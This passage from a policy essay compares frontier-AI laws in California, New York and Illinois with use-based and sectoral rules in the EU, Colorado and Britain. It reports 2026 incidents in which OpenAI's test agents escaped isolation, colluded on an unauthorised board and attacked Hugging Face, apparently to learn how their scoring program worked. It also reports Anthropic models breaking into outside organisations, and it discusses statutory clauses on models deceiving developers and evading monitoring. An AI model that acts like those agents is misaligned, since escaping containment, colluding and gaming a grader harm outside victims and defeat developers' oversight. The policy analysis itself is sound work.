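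Wiener called the veto a setback, according to Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*. The same day, Newsom announced that Li would help lead the state's work on new safeguards, with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

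## State laws after the veto: California, New York and Illinois

Newsom's expert group, led by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, gave him its advice nine months after the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Because AI companies know the most about their own models, the state would trust them to design their own precautions. In return, the companies would have to disclose what they do, and outsiders would check it.

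Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, their tests before release and the effects of their models afterwards. They also wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists "adaptive regulatory thresholds", which change with the technology, among their main recommendations. They preferred training compute to other thresholds based on cost, but thought it was best combined with other measures. They generally advised against thresholds based on broad features of a company. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by size and cost, so his experts were closer to the bill on this point than to his veto message.

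Wiener based his next bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and drops SB 1047's cost test. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material change by the developer, so it covers much of the extra training that produces reasoning models. The bill doesn't mention the computation that went into a "teacher" model whose output the developer used to train the new model (distillation). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models, and warns that developers could game a threshold if they are allowed to leave out discarded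 branches of their work.

Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses.

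Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about dangerous models, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 makes the voluntary promises of the Seoul summit mandatory but sets no minimum standard for what a company must promise.

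SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's direct controls. It does not forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it requires neither a shutdown capability nor audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics had called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 called for developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and for yearly outside audits after a delay to let the auditing industry grow, but the final law includes neither provision.

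SB 53's fines are also smaller than SB 1047's. Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached $14 million for a $140 million training run. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)). A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

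The state has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on people inside the companies to report problems. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, and can recover legal fees if they win a lawsuit. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company.

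### Evading the developer's control

Most of these duties depend on the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
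- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is a form of misuse, while a model evading control is a form of loss of control. Unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks could be either, since a criminal might start a model on a task and leave it to run. But the definition seems to exclude an attack that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. California therefore narrowed its coverage of ordinary hacking and added an explicit reference to models that evade control. Legislators who feared only misuse would be unlikely to have made both changes.

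The law's opening findings list loss of control, hacking and biological attacks as examples of risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, also classes loss of control as a malfunction. Calling it a malfunction makes the danger sound like a product fault, which a legislator can accept without believing that machines will have goals.

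Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (by then called Encode), also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another group concerned with severe risks from AI, replaced the third sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The campaign had therefore changed little, even though SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One kind of incident is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause concerns the model's own tendencies, and fear of terrorists or hackers doesn't explain it. The other three kinds require actual harm,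 such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that escaped and copied itself to foreign servers but hurt nobody, even though the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes evading control.

### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 applies even to models that a developer never places on the market, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must provide for a review before extensive internal use. Agent-centred views hold that a system could do harm before anyone sells it, and these requirements apply that idea more directly than anything in the EU Act or Biden's order.

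Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, which gives the state some power over the company, but the company decides how demanding the framework is.

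Few people will read the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests and open only to officials with a specific need. The reporting section, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this permission does not mention the summaries. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly filing could become a formality, because companies have to file even when nothing has changed. That concern seems justified unless someone with technical knowledge reads the filings and can ask about them.

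### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original version was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, which would have closed part of the gap in California's definition. According to Mondaq, a company counted as large once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

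Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced much of its text with California's. They swapped the spending test for California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

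New York kept one advantage over California, an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write and enforce rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. If a new training method made 10^26 operations a poor threshold, California would need another statute to replace it.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

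| Law | Trigger | Harms named | Loss-of-control wording | Duties | Maximum penalties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons, unsupervised crimes or evasion of control | A model evades its developer's or user's control, or deceives its developer to subvert monitoring | Framework, model reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
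| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tests | Close to California's | The same definition of a reportable incident | Framework, incident reports and a disclosure filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models; the audit also needs revenue above $500 million | Close to California's | The same definition of a reportable incident | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

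Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models operate nationwide. This weakens OpenAI's complaint against SB 1047 about a patchwork of state laws. However, the weaknesses in California's definitions also spread to the other two states with the rest of the text.

The Illinois audit restores one of SB 1047's main requirements, but Latham & Watkins describe it as a compliance audit. An auditor can find that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework. If the company never promised to look for hidden goals, though, passing the audit is no evidence that its models lack them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A yearly audit is still better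 than relying on a company's own account of whether it kept its promises.

### Who will do the checking

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, which creates a system of independent verification organisations that would assess AI models and systems. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that a state agency must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. Newsom also signed AB 1405 the same day, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CIO Dive).

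SB 813 increases the supply of qualified checkers, for whom Illinois creates demand. California's SB 53 still only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, an earlier version of SB 813, which the non-profit Fathom sponsored, would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The commission might have developed the common standards that SB 53 lacks.

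Verifiers will struggle to be independent, partly because testing is expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the break-in. This doesn't discredit METR's findings, but a certified verifier shouldn't have to depend on such help from the company it is investigating.

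### Regulating the company instead of the model

Three weeks after the California report came out, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. They proposed using a trigger such as spending on AI research to decide which companies qualify. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

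A single model is an awkward unit of regulation for a company that runs many. If a company trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, it uses nine times SB 53's threshold in total, but none of the models is a frontier model under the law. The company may combine several of them in one product, keep others for its own research, and replace them all within months. Much of the information a regulator would want is also about the company, such as who can copy the weights, who can stop a release, and how well the company isolates its tests.

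The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the problem. The agents ran on two models, one of which OpenAI had not released (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Asking which model was unsafe would reveal less than asking why OpenAI's isolated test environment had a way out. Caputo (2025) argues against relying on compute for a different reason. Large training runs used to help governments predict which companies would make the next advance, but such predictions become harder if progress depends less on scaling up the first stage of training.

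A developer-level rule also has gaps. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory may have none. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A trigger based on AI research spending would cover such a company, but officials would have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies would have a reason to book the costs elsewhere. Neither trigger would cover a small group that distils a dangerous model or strips the safeguards from an open one. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

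The state laws already partly regulate developers rather than individual models. Compute still determines whether SB 53 applies, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue and no frontier model has no duties under it. Above the compute threshold, revenue determines how much a company must do. The heaviest duties, including the framework, the internal-use summaries and the anonymous channel for whistleblowers, concern the company's conduct across all its frontier models. Only the reports published at release apply model by model. Replacing the compute test with a spending test would probably make little difference at present, since few companies can afford to develop a frontier model.

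Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also suits the agent-centred view better than the early focus on models among that view's supporters. If the danger is a system that acts inside the laboratory, the law has to cover the laboratory's access controls and monitoring, which belong to the company.

### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group claimed OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied, because the safeguards were meant for models that could also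 work autonomously for long periods.

Fortune (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves, since an ambiguous framework is harder to break. It also supports the prediction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

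The attack on Hugging Face then tested the incident-reporting rule. Arnold and Llerena, who work at LawAI, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Because nobody was injured, only the clause about deception could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But the clause also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it was doubtful that the attack did so. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to decide this before they file a report, although reports are meant to help decide it.

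On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. So SB 53 did not require the developer to tell the state that it had lost control of AI agents, even though the law names this danger. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

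Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, because developers would have had to report a model's unrequested behaviour even without proof of deception or injury. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. The loss of the audits probably mattered more. Under SB 1047, independent auditors would have checked OpenAI's precautions from 2026. Instead, OpenAI chose which investigators to admit, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been.

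Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack. He also said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. SB 53, California's law for frontier models, is not on that list. General laws may prove more useful to him because they do not depend on SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

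In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security, and that they do more to stop models from getting round internal controls (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The proposal addresses what models do unprompted, which is the agent-centred concern, and it came after the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents had shown that this concern was realistic.

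Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's expert group, worked with Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published that November. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents. The summary can include only reported incidents, and by the state's own reading, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

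## Rules for uses and sectors as the alternative

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build frontier models. Many critics of such laws would rather regulate the employer, bank or hospital that uses a model. Hacker and colleagues had argued for this in Europe, and Ng had done so in California. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that safety is not a property of a model. They then developed a general account of how AI spreads through society and who can control it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

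### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which changed most of the economy but took decades. AI methods can improve suddenly, but companies then have to build products with them, and people have to change how they work. This takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, for instance to price insurance or judge whether an offender will commit another crime. Most of it used simple statistical methods that were decades old. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

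Slow adoption gives regulators time to act, and in the most dangerous fields a regulator already exists. Aviation authorities held AI to the safety standards they already had. The self-driving car company Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The essay also describes a failure, in which social media companies adopted recommendation algorithms quickly, the resulting harms were hard to trace to any product, and regulators were slow to respond.

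Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they reject the agent-centred premise that a capable system will then gain enough power to escape control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from it, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit what a system can do, through narrow permissions, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions. Companies already use such measures to contain faulty software and dishonest staff.

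Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would ever give an important job to a machine with dangerous goals. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that follows instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of a system that behaves well until it has power, because such a system would pass the early trials. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it, so their argument depends heavily on how well those methods work.

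The essay calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the doubt. For AI, the equivalent measurements would include propensity tests, so the comparison supports at least one policy that people with the agent-centred view also want.

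Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would fund research on risks, build early warning systems, and strengthen defences such as software security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They would avoid licences and bans on open models, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and because relying on a few models means that one flaw can affect everybody. The programme goes beyond rules for uses, since it includes transparency duties for developers, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 adopted all three in some form five months later.

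### What the replies dispute

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees mainly about speed. The research group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make today's assumptions about AI's limitations irrelevant. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more "unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Narayanan has since been more open about the limits of his view. In a July 2026 lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework is correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. That is a reasonable position for a forecaster, but legislators must choose rules before they know whether the pattern will hold.

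Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, appeared about a year after the essay. It accepts that the effects on jobs have been slow, but disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for safety because an overseer is a poor safeguard if the system can easily persuade them.

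The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also accepted the account of jobs but rejected the account of risk. He argued that AI produces new dangers that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping a company from selling a product. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider a measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They saw the voluntary pre-release testing that the White House was then considering as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. The export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic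 models a few weeks later fit their definition of an extraordinary measure fairly well.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so slow adoption does not protect against misuse. For that protection, they rely on defenders benefiting from AI at least as much as attackers do. They don't apply the concession to loss of control, but it applies just as well, since an AI system can break into a network whose owner has not adopted AI. They also admit that governments have an "underwhelming" record on resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a licence needs far fewer people to agree.

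The two camps agree on some policies. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three people who helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. According to an online abstract, they agreed on transparency from developers, independent audits, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself. Audits and transparency are duties on developers, so even the most prominent advocates of regulating use wanted some law to apply to developers as well.

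### The EU's high-risk uses

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk as part of a product such as a medical device. The company that supplies the system must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer or hospital that uses it must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it and monitor how it performs.

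Narayanan and Kapoor, who support regulating uses, think such lists can be a mistake, because tasks within a field may differ in risk more than the fields do. A program that rejects job applicants, for example, is riskier than one that only turns scanned CVs into text. The Act partly deals with this by exempting systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, unless they profile people. But companies then have to work out whether their systems are exempt, and according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on this were still a draft in July 2026.

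The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the AI Omnibus took effect and postponed them. It moved the deadline for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and the deadline for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* adds that machinery makers escaped double regulation after lobbying by the German chancellor. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists changes that tighten the law, including new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

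No authority has enforced the high-risk duties, because they have never applied. This weakens the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, which counted the Act's strict requirements among the things that slow dangerous uses of AI. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In 2023, critics of licensing had rightly objected that nobody knew how to test a frontier model. Rules for uses had a similar problem, since Europe had no finished standards for hiring tools.

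### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI uses, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to offer them a job. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The businesses also had to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact every year, and let people correct their data and appeal decisions.

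Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could agree only to delay it until 30 June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court. Enterprise DNA reports that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April and that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original law never took effect.

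Use-based rules aren't necessarily easier to pass or defend, even though opponents of model-level rules recommend them as the practical choice. Musk cautiously supported SB 1047, a model-level bill, but his company sued Colorado over its use-based law.

Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the law drops the earlier act's duty of care and yearly assessments, and that only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the remaining requirements to the credit-reporting law of 1970. If a tool contributes to a bad outcome for someone, the business must explain the decision and offer meaningful human review. Developers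 are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to by contract (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

A rejected applicant will therefore be able to challenge a decision, but the new law no longer requires anyone to look for bias beforehand. This is a serious loss, since one applicant can rarely tell whether a tool treats a whole group unfairly. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but somebody has to suspect a problem before they sue.

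SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but it may not be enforceable that day because the court's suspension also covers the new law. According to LawFuel, the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI will file once the state has finished writing its detailed rules.

### Britain's existing regulators

Britain chose sectoral regulation in a March 2023 policy paper, which asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within the powers they already had. Under this approach, using AI does not in itself create any legal duties. A hospital answers to health regulators and an employer must follow equality law, whether they use a language model or a paper form. This system is the closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's ideas because they prefer several regulators to one.

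Its enforcement record is modest, but better than that of the other two. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, has acted under existing law. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to monitor staff attendance. Later that year it audited companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The companies accepted or partly accepted all of the ICO's almost 300 recommendations.

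The main weakness of this approach is regulators' limited capacity. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it. On 4 February 2026 the ICO, the equality regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom gave evidence to *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), an inquiry by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, and warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. In September the Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, called for an independent watchdog with the power to block AI deployments and require audits. Three UK lawmakers supported its report, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

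Lord Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, had already called for a law that cuts across sectors, and described the existing approach as "wait and see, voluntary, partial". Lord Harper, who had served in the government that designed the approach, defended it in June. He wanted existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties to support growth, and opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A single regulator would solve the problem of thirteen small AI teams, but it would know less about medicine than the medicines regulator. Specialist staff shared by all the existing regulators might help more and sooner.

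The UK government promised a law on the most powerful AI models. A witness complained to a parliamentary committee that it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" and so would do little about systems like ChatGPT. Ministers had not introduced the law by September 2026. Britain was therefore relying on sector regulators for existing harms and, for loss of control, on an institute without legal powers.

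### One model in three settings

Suppose a Californian company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in America and Europe. One customer builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and another builds a system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The company's own engineers use the model as a coding agent that works on their training software overnight without supervision.

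| Kind of rule | Hiring tool | Hospital triage | Coding agent inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based | EU: risk checks, documents and human oversight from December 2027. Colorado: explanation and human review from January 2027 | EU: the same duties as for hiring, from December 2027 | None, because software development is not a listed use |
| Sectoral | Equality and data-protection law | Medical-device law and hospital inspection | Data-protection law, if the agent handles personal data |
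| Model-level | EU: the developer documents the model for the tool's maker and tests it for systemic risks | EU: the same documents and tests | EU: disputed for an unreleased model |
| Developer-level | California: a safety framework, which covers only catastrophic risks | California: the same framework | California: a framework that covers internal use, summaries for the state, and whistleblower protection |

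Suppose the hiring tool ranks people lower if their CV mentions a women's football team. The model developer's tests for weapons and hacking skills would not reveal this. The tool's maker can find the fault by submitting pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, without seeing the model's training data. Finding out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group is harder, because the tester needs to know who belongs to it. The AI Omnibus makes this easier by widening the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The fault may still be hard to repair, because its cause may lie in the model. If fifty companies build hiring tools on the same model, they may all run similar tests and find the same bias, but only the model developer can correct it at the source.

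In hospitals, the use-based and sectoral rules largely duplicate each other. A company that sells triage software as a medical device must already show that it works, and the AI Act will require a second set of risk checks and documents. The Act lets the company combine the two, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming Commission guidelines on doing so. Both sets of rules can catch faults that no test of the general model would show. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to be a useful clue. Someone had to compare the tool's predictions with what happened on real wards to find out how badly it performed.

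Neither set of rules works as well when a nurse types a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot. The developer sells the chatbot for general use, so it is probably not a medical device, and the hospital may not know that its staff rely on it. Requiring the developer to test the model's medical advice would be useful here, but the EU's model-level rules don't clearly do so, because their heaviest duties concern disasters.

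The coding agent is subject to the fewest rules and could do the most widespread damage. It has no customers and makes no decisions about job applicants or patients, but it may have access to the model's weights and the internet. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test in July 2026, so such harm is no longer hard to imagine. California would require the company to have a plan for internal use, but would let it decide how strict the plan is.

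Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control suit this agent very well. Somebody should monitor it and give it access only to the files it needs. Their policy suits it less well, because they hold that risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, and this agent's job is development. Narayanan said in his July lecture that software engineers and AI researchers were among the first to have to adapt to AI. If so, adoption may be fastest inside the companies that build the models, where the argument from slow adoption is least reassuring.

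A legislature could close this gap and keep use-based rules by listing unsupervised agents with access to model weights or outside networks as a high-risk use. The duty would then fall mostly on AI developers, and a regulator would have to inspect their internal security, so in practice this would be close to a developer-level rule.

### Where the two kinds of rule fit together

The critics are right that model-level rules cannot reach many of the harms people suffer from AI now. A compute threshold will never cover the simple statistical programs that price insurance or predict crime, and a test for dangerous capabilities does not measure whether an employer treats women fairly. The harm from bad medical advice depends on the patient and on who checks the answer. A rule based on what a system is for can also cover small specialised models, which Newsom cited in his argument against SB 1047.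 None of these reasons for regulation requires the agent-centred view.

The critics are wrong if they think rules for uses are enough, because such rules do not cover the theft of a model's weights or harm during training or testing. These gaps matter even if the only threats are spies and criminals. They are more serious on the agent-centred view, because the model itself could also be the cause.

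Most of the duties can coexist. The developer is best placed to protect the weights, supervise its own agents and correct faults that every product inherits, while a business using a product is best placed to test it on its own applicants or patients. This works only if they share information. A hospital needs to know when the model its triage system runs on has changed, and the developer needs to know when fifty hiring tools share a fault. The EU Act has the beginnings of such a system, though only the half that covers models applies so far.

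Rules about open release are much harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available so that defenders can use them and no company becomes indispensable, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who fears loss of control may want to keep the weights of the most capable models private for that reason. A law that requires testing before publication can satisfy both sides for a while, but when a test finds a serious danger, officials will have to decide whether the developer may publish.

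## Agent break-ins of 2026 and the bills in Congress

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They had no customers, and no use-based rule covers the job they were doing. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR published the findings of its own investigation. By then members of Congress had introduced two bills on frontier models, and two more followed in September.

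METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers.

Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that have acknowledged such major security lapses.

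### What the break-ins show

The July attack supports two claims of the agent-centred view that had been mostly theoretical. Nobody with bad intentions asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no malicious user for a rule against misuse to stop. The harm also came before release, since the agents were running inside a test and one of the two models involved was not yet public. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues had recommended checking whether models collude with other AI systems, which probably seemed one of their more far-fetched recommendations at the time.

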